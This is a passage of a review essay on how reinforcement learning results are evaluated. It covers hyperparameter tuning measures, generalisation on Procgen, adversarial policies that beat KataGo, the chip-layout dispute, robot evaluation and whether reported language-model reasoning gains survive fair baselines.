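Random search did best on three of the four tasks. It fell behind with longer training on HalfCheetah, scoring 5,024 after ten million steps, while a deep method called SAC scored about 11,500.

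This comparison wasn't fair either. Mania and colleagues chose the settings for random search on the same three seeds they used to report its scores, and they estimated the other methods' scores from published graphs. They also removed a bonus for staying upright from the training reward on several tasks. On Humanoid, an agent can earn up to 5,000 points from this bonus just by standing still, so a method that explores cautiously can get stuck doing that.

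In a further test with 100 new seeds per task, random search succeeded about 70% of the time, except on Walker2d, where it succeeded only 20% of the time. It is therefore not a reliable replacement for deep methods. But its weighted sums scored more than 11,500 points on Humanoid, the highest score reported on that task at the time. A high score on these tasks was therefore poor evidence that an agent needed a neural network.

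Old deep methods can also be stronger than their published scores suggest. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) trained DQN on 60 Atari games with Adam, a newer optimiser than the original RMSProp. They also replaced its Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, with the ordinary squared error. This combination did better on the great majority of games. The change of loss alone can't explain the improvement, because with RMSProp the squared error tended to do worse than the Huber loss.

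Rainbow's developers trained it with the Adam optimiser when they compared it with the original DQN. Some of its lead may therefore have come from Adam rather than from the six improvements it combined, but the published scores don't show how much. The optimiser's effect also depends on the algorithm. Andrychowicz and colleagues found little difference between Adam and RMSProp for PPO-style agents controlling simulated bodies.

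### Settings that suit one game and not another

A baseline's published settings might be good enough if they worked well everywhere. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) tested this with about 108,000 runs in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. They varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents, DER and a version of DrQ, on the 26 games of Atari 100k, with five seeds each. They trained the agents for 400,000 frames, and also for 40 million frames with fewer hyperparameter values.

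For each hyperparameter, they ranked the possible values by final score and measured how much the ranks changed between conditions. If $\text{range}(h)$ is the difference between the highest and lowest rank of a value $h$, and there are $m$ values, the measure is

$$\text{THC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{h}\frac{\text{range}(h)}{m-1}.$$

Suppose batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 rank first, second and third on one game and in the reverse order on another. The ranges of their ranks are 2, 0 and 2. Dividing each by 2 and averaging gives a measure of (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. The measure would be 0 if the order were the same on both games.

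Good settings mostly carried over between the two agents, which is not surprising because both descend from DQN, but they mostly did not carry over between the two data budgets. One of the settings that most needed retuning was a tiny constant in Adam whose only purpose is to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. The rankings of settings changed most between games. For example, the best batch sizes for Kangaroo were among the worst for Gopher.

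The measure counts changes in rank, so it doesn't show how many points a poor setting loses, though Obando-Ceron and colleagues did treat values with overlapping results as tied. Their results are still a problem for the common practice of tuning on three to five games and then testing on the whole suite, because a different choice of tuning games could change the settings and perhaps which algorithm wins. Researchers don't always use the same settings for a baseline either. The DER in this study counts rewards over ten steps, while van Hasselt and colleagues used 20.

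### Two ways to count the cost of tuning

In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) propose that an algorithm's score should account for how hard the algorithm is to set up. To show why, they give the extreme example of an algorithm that treats every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning would do all the learning, and the algorithm would appear to play perfectly from the start.

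An algorithm is called complete if it needs no information from the user except basic facts about the task, such as the number of possible actions. Developers can make an existing algorithm complete by specifying a range for each hyperparameter and drawing new values at random for every run. An algorithm that works well only with a few of those settings will then get a low average score.

To combine tasks, Jordan and colleagues convert each score $x$ on task $j$ into a percentile:

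$$F_j(x) = \sum_i w_{j,i}\,\Pr(X_{i,j} \le x), \qquad y_i = \sum_j q_j\,\mathbb{E}\left[F_j(X_{i,j})\right].$$

$X_{i,j}$ is the score of algorithm $i$ in a random run on task $j$. The weights $w_{j,i}$ and $q_j$ set the importance of each reference algorithm and each task, and $y_i$ is the algorithm's overall score.

Suppose in five random runs on one task, a new algorithm scores 90, 45, 30, 20 and 10, while an old one scores 70, 65, 60, 55 and 50. After tuning, the new algorithm wins 90 to 70. With equal weights, its percentiles among the ten scores are 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.40. The old algorithm averages 0.70, so it is the better choice for someone who can't tune.

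Adkins and colleagues object that people don't choose settings at random in practice. The result also depends on the ranges developers specify. A narrow range around good values is useful knowledge if it works on new tasks, but developers could find it by tuning on the test tasks, which would bring back the original problem.

Adkins and colleagues instead measure how much an algorithm gains from separate tuning on each task. They rescale the scores on each task so that the 5th percentile of all results is 0 and the 95th is 1. If $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the rescaled score of setting $h$ on task $e$, and there are $n$ tasks, the sensitivity is

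$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h).$$

The first part is the average score when each task uses its own best setting, and the second is the average when all tasks share the one setting that works best overall. Here is an invented example with two algorithms and two settings each.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A, first setting | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
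| Algorithm A, second setting | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm B, first setting | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Algorithm B, second setting | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

When each algorithm is tuned separately for each task, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8. With one setting for both tasks, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.75. Sensitivity, the drop in score between the two, is 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B, so A leads only when the algorithms are tuned for each task.

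Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that normalise some part of the learning process. They tested 625 settings of each on five simulated bodies, with 200 runs per setting and body, or more than 4.3 million runs in total. The three variants that normalised the advantage, $A$ in PPO's formula, raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, although many researchers had believed that normalisation made PPO easier to tune. For two of the three, sensitivity rose by more than the score did. No variant clearly raised the score while lowering sensitivity.

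A single sensitivity figure may not show whether an algorithm needs careful tuning of one hyperparameter or a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore also report the smallest number of hyperparameters that need separate tuning for each task to reach 95% of the best score. Both measures depend on the tasks and settings tested, and the five bodies in those tasks are fairly similar.

### When tuning is progress

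Someone who only needs a good agent has little reason to care whether its score comes from a new theory or from better starting weights. PPO still scores 17% higher on Hopper with its code changes, and the retuned Rainbow still learns more from two hours of play. The cause matters to someone who wants to build on the result, because the same changes can sometimes help an older method just as much, as PPO's code changes did for TRPO.

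Some algorithms also need little tuning. DreamerV3, the agent with the highest median in the 200-million-frame comparison, worked on more than 150 tasks with one configuration, its developers reported in *Nature* in 2025. Separate tuning for each task therefore can't explain its scores, though this doesn't show how much effort went into finding that configuration.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that no single set of hyperparameters would ever perform strongly everywhere. DreamerV3 is evidence against the broadest reading of that claim, which was based on two older agents. DreamerV3 might still score higher if it were tuned separately for each task, and $\Phi$ would measure the difference. Adkins and colleagues included several of DreamerV3's techniques in their PPO variants and did not find that they made PPO less sensitive to its hyperparameters. But those techniques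 may work differently inside DreamerV3, and they may matter more on tasks whose rewards differ greatly in size.

### What a fair comparison should report

One remedy is to allow each algorithm only one setting for all tasks. Adkins and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark by Patterson and others that compares algorithms by their average normalised score on this basis. Where researchers tune more freely, readers need several things to judge the result:

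- The values they tried for every method, including the baseline, and how many runs and samples the search took.
- The tasks and seeds they used to choose the settings, with final scores from new seeds.
- The score with one setting for all tasks, next to any score from separate tuning.
- The old method's score with the new method's code changes, wherever they fit.
- The score of a simple method such as random search, if one can attempt the task.

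The computing time these comparisons require is an obstacle. Five full-length runs on each Atari game already take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, and every extra setting adds as much again. Researchers who can run only a few trials can still divide them equally between the old method and the new one.

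## Do benchmark gains carry over to new tasks and to the real world?

Few people need a program that plays Atari or makes a simulated robot hop. Readers are interested in a new algorithm because it might help with a problem of their own, which its developers cannot know in advance. Vinitsky (2026) calls this the "hidden challenge problem" in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*. He argues that every paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm is in effect a claim about generalisation, and that scores on standard benchmarks are very weak evidence for that claim.

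In his view, progress was easier to measure in image recognition, because sorting the photographs in ImageNet was interesting in itself and resembled many other useful tasks. A better score there probably meant that the method would work better elsewhere too. Reinforcement learning has no comparable task, so readers of a new paper take the idea, ignore the results table and keep using PPO, which has already worked on games, robots and language models. A new technique becomes standard only after it has contributed to a large success, even though it might reduce performance on the next problem.

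This could explain why better algorithms go unused, but it doesn't show that better algorithms exist. PPO may also have lasted because it works well, since Andrychowicz and colleagues found that its objective outperformed the alternatives on four of five simulated bodies. Its reputation is also imperfect evidence, because far more people try the default method than any rival, and failures are rarely published.

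Vinitsky also complains that the field has no agreed way to turn benchmark results into a ranking. Good statistics can show that one algorithm does better on Atari and another on MuJoCo, but not which to use on a third problem. Rankings can conflict even within what looks like a single task. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compares two standard versions of Hopper, the one-legged robot, and shows that the choice of version can change which algorithm looks better.

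His remedy is to test each change on a very large number of benchmarks and keep it only if it improves on the previous best under a fixed ranking rule. Fast simulators such as PufferLib, which reimplements environments in efficient C code, would make this practical. He concedes that the benchmarks would still be stand-ins for the real problem, and that fast simulators mainly help algorithms that spend most of their time waiting for the environment. BBF would gain little from a faster Atari simulator because it performs eight network updates per step.

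Whether a gain carries over also depends on whether a researcher reuses the trained agent on the new task or trains a new agent with the same algorithm. An algorithm can work well on many games and still produce agents that fail when the game they were trained on changes slightly.

### How many levels must an agent see?

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured how well agents perform on levels they weren't trained on, using a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The levels are computer-generated, like Procgen's, so researchers can choose exactly how many an agent trains on and then test it on others.

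They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. They used the shallow network from the 2015 version of DQN and a deeper one, and ran each combination five times. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents completed.

| Training levels | Shallow network, familiar levels | Shallow network, new levels | Deeper network, familiar levels | Deeper network, new levels |
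|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels almost never fails on those levels, but it fails on a third of new ones. A benchmark that tested agents only on familiar levels would rank a shallow network trained on 100 levels above the same network trained on unlimited levels, even though the second is a much better player. It would also show little of the deeper network's advantage, which, with 500 training levels, is 1.3 percentage points on familiar levels and almost 10 on new ones.

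The number of training levels an agent needs to do as well on new levels depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the squares around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones. The gap closed only when agents trained on about 128,000 mazes.

Several standard techniques from image recognition helped agents on new CoinRun levels, including penalizing large network weights and blanking out random patches of the screen. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped even more. Deep reinforcement learning researchers had seldom used the image recognition techniques, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest this is because the techniques show no visible benefit when agents are tested on their training levels. If so, the benchmarks had discouraged researchers from using methods that make agents more adaptable.

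*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training ones. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels, probably because easier levels teach skills that help with harder ones.

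They also imitated Atari by giving agents the same levels in the same order. An agent began every episode on the first level, moved on when it succeeded and started over when it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, and its learning curve looked good. When the researchers then shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Sticky actions, the random repeats that make the Brute fail on Atari, would not reveal this, because they interfere with the agent's moves but don't change the level.

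Memorising a sequence is fine if the user only ever needs that sequence. Procgen's new levels are only mildly novel, since they come from the same generator as the old ones and follow the same rules. An agent that completes 98% of new CoinRun levels may still be unable to play any other game.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Go may be a better test of adaptability, because the opponent is always trying to create difficult positions. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and more search makes it stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo.

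These adversaries played legal moves against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could query its network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first exploit made KataGo, playing without search, pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. With a hard-coded rule against premature passing, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against this adversary.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the version with the rule and found a deeper flaw. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

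This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

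The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick by studying its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other superhuman programs share the flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used the same trick to beat several more.

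KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against an updated network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the updated networks, the adversary won 47% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same trick. A fixed test against the original adversary would have missed this weakness.

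Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had trained with it for longer, and also tested two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, to test whether the weakness came from the way a convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Each row below gives the win rate of an adversary trained or retrained against the program in that row.

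| Program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries exploit rings. Another adversary exploits an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo searching 512 positions per move.

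The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking any one known attack took much less computation than finding it. They think a program that trained against a large enough variety of attacks might become safe, but in their own procedure, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

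KataGo can still be called superhuman despite these results, because it beats professionals in ordinary games. Many Atari agents with that label had outscored only one game tester. But the adversary beats KataGo and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single scale of strength can rank professionals, KataGo, the adversary and amateurs. "Superhuman" describes KataGo's results against opponents who play normal, strong Go, not how badly it can do against an opponent looking for a mistake.

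The contest was somewhat unfair to KataGo, because the attacking program could play endless practice games against a frozen copy of it, which is impossible with a human professional. Even so, a novice can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation. The flaw remained through years of rising average strength, and nobody found it until researchers trained a program to look for it.

### Training a new agent on an unfamiliar task

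An algorithm that trains good agents on one benchmark may not do so on another. Rainbow was one of the strongest Atari methods of its day, but when Cobbe and colleagues ran it on Procgen with nearly its default settings, it barely learned anything. After they averaged its updates over eight parallel copies, it improved greatly and clearly beat PPO in several games, though PPO was more consistent across all 16. The small DQN network, which had been good enough for Atari, almost completely failed to train on Procgen, even with PPO.

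Transfer in the other direction went better. The PPO settings tuned for Procgen also gave competitive scores on Atari. One of the researchers, John Schulman, had led the development of PPO, so they may have tuned it more expertly than the other algorithm.

To prevent tuning to the test, the organisers of the 2020 Procgen competition created four extra games for evaluation. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* describes how they ran the submitted algorithms from start to finish on these games. This tested the algorithms themselves, because each had to train new agents on games its designers could not have tuned it for.

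Oh and colleagues similarly used held-out tasks to test the learning rule that their system discovered. The rule is a neural network that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. At first the rule is random, and agents that follow it learn nothing useful. The system lets many agents learn with the rule, estimates how changes to the rule would have affected their scores, and adjusts it accordingly.

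The researchers discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, using only the 57 Atari games. They then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. For another version, Disco103, they added those two suites to the discovery process, for a total of 103 environments. Since Procgen and DMLab-30 were no longer unseen, the researchers compared both versions on three other environments: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

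The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, including some whose screens and actions were very different from those used in discovery. They also improved as the set of discovery environments grew larger and more varied. This is better evidence of transfer than most papers offer, because the rules could not have been tuned to the unseen suites.

This evidence is about the Disco103 learning rule, not the agents, each of which still had to learn its own task from scratch. Every suite was also a simulation that researchers already used as a benchmark. Google DeepMind has published Disco103 and its code, so people with a problem outside those suites can test the rule directly on that problem, which Vinitsky would call the hidden problem.

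Most users of reinforcement learning can't expect an algorithm to work on a new problem without adjustment. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the paper on DreamerV3, notes that moving an algorithm from video games to robots normally means finding new settings, which takes a lot of effort, expertise and computation. Castro notes that practical applications are growing in number, but that most, if not all, have needed a team of reinforcement learning experts. These successes show what such teams could do with an algorithm, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work for somebody else.

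### The dispute over chip layout

Chip layout shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a real-world success. Engineers have to place a chip's large memory blocks so that the wires between components are short and not too crowded. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning agent could do this in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts in power use, speed and area. The agent places one block per move and at the end receives a reward based on a quick estimate of wire length and crowding. It had practised on earlier chip designs, and the team also claimed that this experience carried over to new ones. Google used the method in designing its own AI chips.

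Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published a detailed outside test in 2023. Google had released only part of its code, so they rebuilt the missing pieces and trained the agent from scratch on public designs. They compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and grows less likely to accept harmful ones as it runs. Simulated annealing usually did as well as the agent or better.

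Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not tested their method, because it had skipped pre-training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped training too early. The critics could point to the documentation of Google's public code, where Google had reported comparable results on an open design without pre-training. *Nature* published an addendum to the original paper in September 2024 and did not retract it.

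The San Diego results are evidence against training this agent from scratch with modest computing resources. They are weaker evidence about an agent pretrained on many of Google's own designs, which outsiders cannot obtain. Google's use of the layouts in real chips shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but an older method given the same computing time might have produced equally good ones. Google released a pretrained agent along with the addendum, so a fairer test could compare that agent with a carefully tuned annealing program on the same unseen designs, taking into account the computation used for pretraining.

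### From simulated robots to real ones

The MuJoCo tasks are supposed to stand in for robotics, but a policy that works in a simulator may rely on details that are inaccurate in the simulator, such as the friction of a floor or the delay in a motor. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes getting reinforcement learning to work for robots as future work. Robotics companies currently rely mainly on imitation, in which a model learns to copy recorded human actions. Vedder credits this kind of data, including first-person video and recordings of people steering robots remotely, for the ability of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control robots on basic tasks without further training. If he is right, one of the larger recent advances in robotics owes little to a decade of rising scores on simulated control tasks.

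Vedder expects reinforcement learning to become important later, because models that only imitate are not reliable enough. In the approach he favours, engineers build a simulation from a real scene, train the robot's policy there and then return it to the real robot. This is a forecast, although he states it with great confidence. Language models went through a similar sequence, but a program can check a mathematical answer exactly, while a simulated kitchen only approximates a real one.

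How well a simulator works for evaluating robot policies depends on how closely a policy's simulated success rate matches its rate on the real robot, and on whether the simulator ranks policies in the right order. Suppose policy A succeeds in 95% of simulated attempts and 70% of real ones, while policy B succeeds in 90% and 80%. The simulator is fairly close for B, but a researcher who relied on it would choose A, which does worse on the robot.

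Real trials are slow, and they become less informative as robots improve. Paxton (2026) quoted Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because it takes so long to get a clear signal once models do fairly well. A standard calculation shows that a researcher needs about 90 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% success. An improvement from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, but detecting it takes about 2,300 trials of each policy. At two minutes per trial, the first comparison takes three hours of robot time per policy and the second takes 77 hours.

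## Do reported gains from reinforcement learning in language models survive fair baselines?

Researchers can test a language model in far less time than a robot, but they often use very few questions. Many papers on mathematical reasoning rely on AIME, an American competition exam with 30 questions a year, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

A model normally picks each piece of text partly at random, so its score changes every time it takes the test. If it solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, and its average score over $n$ questions is $\bar p$, the standard error of a single pass is

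$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}.$$

If a model averages 30% on 30 questions, the standard error of its score from one pass is at most $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/30}$, or about 8 points. The error is smaller if the model almost always solves some questions and almost never solves others. For the difference between two such models after one pass each, the standard error is at most about 12 points, so a ten-point lead may be due to chance.

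### Nine models, twenty passes each

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, 40 questions from the AMC 2023 competition and the 500 problems of MATH-500, changing only the evaluation seed between passes. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the two small tests. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst pass, since the standard deviation on 30 questions should not exceed about 9 points. In their main results, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 is mostly between 3 and 7 points. They recommend averaging at least ten passes on tests this small.

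The test settings also mattered. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters produced differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. Some of that may be noise, because rounding differences between machines can have the same effect as a new random seed. With ten passes per cluster, chance alone would typically separate the best and worst of five clusters by four or five points. Switching between two evaluation programs changed one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7% and left another's at 26.6%, but these were averages of only three passes.

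### Retesting the published models

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same rules, running each small test ten times. Other researchers had made some of these models by training R1-Distill-1.5B further with reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained that 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate the answers of R1, its much larger reasoning model. Other retested models started from base models in Alibaba's Qwen family. The instruction-tuned models in the table are Alibaba's own finished versions.

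| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, base** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
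| Open Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| Instruction-tuned | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Among the models built on R1-Distill-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues accept only DeepScaleR's gains as significant across the tests. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on each AIME exam.

Their verdict may be slightly harsh on two of the others. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times its standard error, and FastCuRL's gain of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 is 2.3 times its standard error. With so many comparisons, a few gains this large could be due to chance, but the data don't show that the true gains are zero.

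Reinforcement learning brought larger improvements when it started from a base model. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH-500 and 7 on AIME 2024, but almost nothing on the newer AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues see as a sign of overfitting. It also scored below Alibaba's instruction-tuned model on MATH-500. The exception was Open Reasoner-Zero, which beat the instruction-tuned model on five of the six tests. (The paper's text describes a win on all six, but its table gives Open Reasoner-Zero 31.6 on the Minerva test and the instruction-tuned model 34.9.)

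Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, generalises better than reinforcement learning. Their comparison does not cleanly separate the two methods, because several of the supervised models learned from solutions written by R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Alibaba also used reinforcement learning to produce its instruction-tuned mathematics models.

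### Rewards from a coin toss

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a stranger result, which suggested that the rewards themselves might hardly matter. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were correct, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points. The first public version gave gains of about 16 points for random rewards and 25 for rewarding correct answers, according to co-author Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

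The effect mostly disappeared with Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which improved little or got worse. Even the Qwen mathematics models gained little from random and incorrect rewards on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models.

The training algorithm, GRPO, offers one explanation. For each problem it samples a group of answers, 16 in these experiments, and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

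$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. When a coin toss decides the rewards, $A_i$ averages zero for every answer, so the increases and decreases in likelihood should cancel out.

But GRPO also uses PPO's clipping, which ignores further pushes in the same direction once a probability has moved by 20%. A piece of text with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, since that would make 1.02, so clipping never blocks an upward push. Its probability can fall below 0.68, though, and clipping then blocks further downward pushes, so under random rewards it drifts upward on average. A piece of text with a probability of 0.02 can easily cross both limits, at 0.016 and 0.024, so it doesn't get the same upward drift. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to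 do.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code in its answers, even though it can't run it. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. Of these, 61% were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python, which added 15 points.

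When they turned clipping off, random rewards brought no consistent improvement, though performance still rose or fell in individual runs. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues similarly found that random rewards had no effect under two algorithms without the bias from clipping. In their GRPO runs, performance rose with one seed and fell with another.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards led to steady improvement, but training with random rewards was unstable.

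Both explanations can be partly true. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, also describes evidence that the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family benefit too. That would support the explanation based on the starting model's strength. According to the review, the question is still open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

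### Did seven papers understate their starting models?

Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3%. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for such gaps in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the scores before training were well below those in Alibaba's reports or in standardised tests. In several cases, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had elsewhere. They argued that better prompts, sampling settings or answer extraction might have produced the same improvement without training.

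One objection is that the critics compared scores from different test setups. A better setup might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gain intact. Checking this would require testing both models in the same way. The critics replied that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They also defended the narrower claim that a higher score is poor evidence of better reasoning if new test settings can raise it just as much.

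Shao and colleagues supplied part of the missing evidence by testing the untrained model with several prompts:

| Prompt | MATH-500 score before training |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 |
| A short label, "Math Problem" | 55.8 |
| The prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 |
| The prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2 |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8 |

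The prompt therefore accounts for most of the gap between 49.4 and 64.3. Placeholder text added 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards. Random rewards brought the model to 70.8 and correct rewards to 78.5. Measured against the best untrained score, the gains shrink to 2 and about 10 points. This comparison may be too strict, because the trained models might also do better with another prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that its training results hold across several prompts.

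The starting model was performing far below what it could already do, so the critique makes the finding that random rewards can raise a score less surprising but does not refute it.

### When do random rewards help?

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such results depend on how good the model already is at the task. The team measured this initial ability with pass@k, which can reveal some relevant ability even if a model's first answer is usually wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and logic puzzles.

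| Task and model | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| MATH-500, Llama | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Operation puzzles, Qwen | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Operation puzzles, Llama | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| SynLogic puzzles, Qwen | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |
| SynLogic puzzles, Llama | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

Both models had high pass@k on the Operation puzzles, which ask them to apply newly defined mathematical operations, and both improved on these puzzles with random rewards. Neither could complete the wording of the puzzles from a partial prompt, so memorised test questions probably didn't cause the gains. On tasks where the models were weak, random rewards mostly had little effect or made the models worse. Qwen's gain of almost 9 points on SynLogic doesn't fit this pattern well.

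Correct rewards raised the score in every row, and by much more than random rewards on the hardest puzzles. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than fix a model's formatting. But the first row has the problem that Chandak and colleagues described. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same Qwen base model at 64.6 on MATH-500, higher than the 57.5 it scored after training with random rewards.

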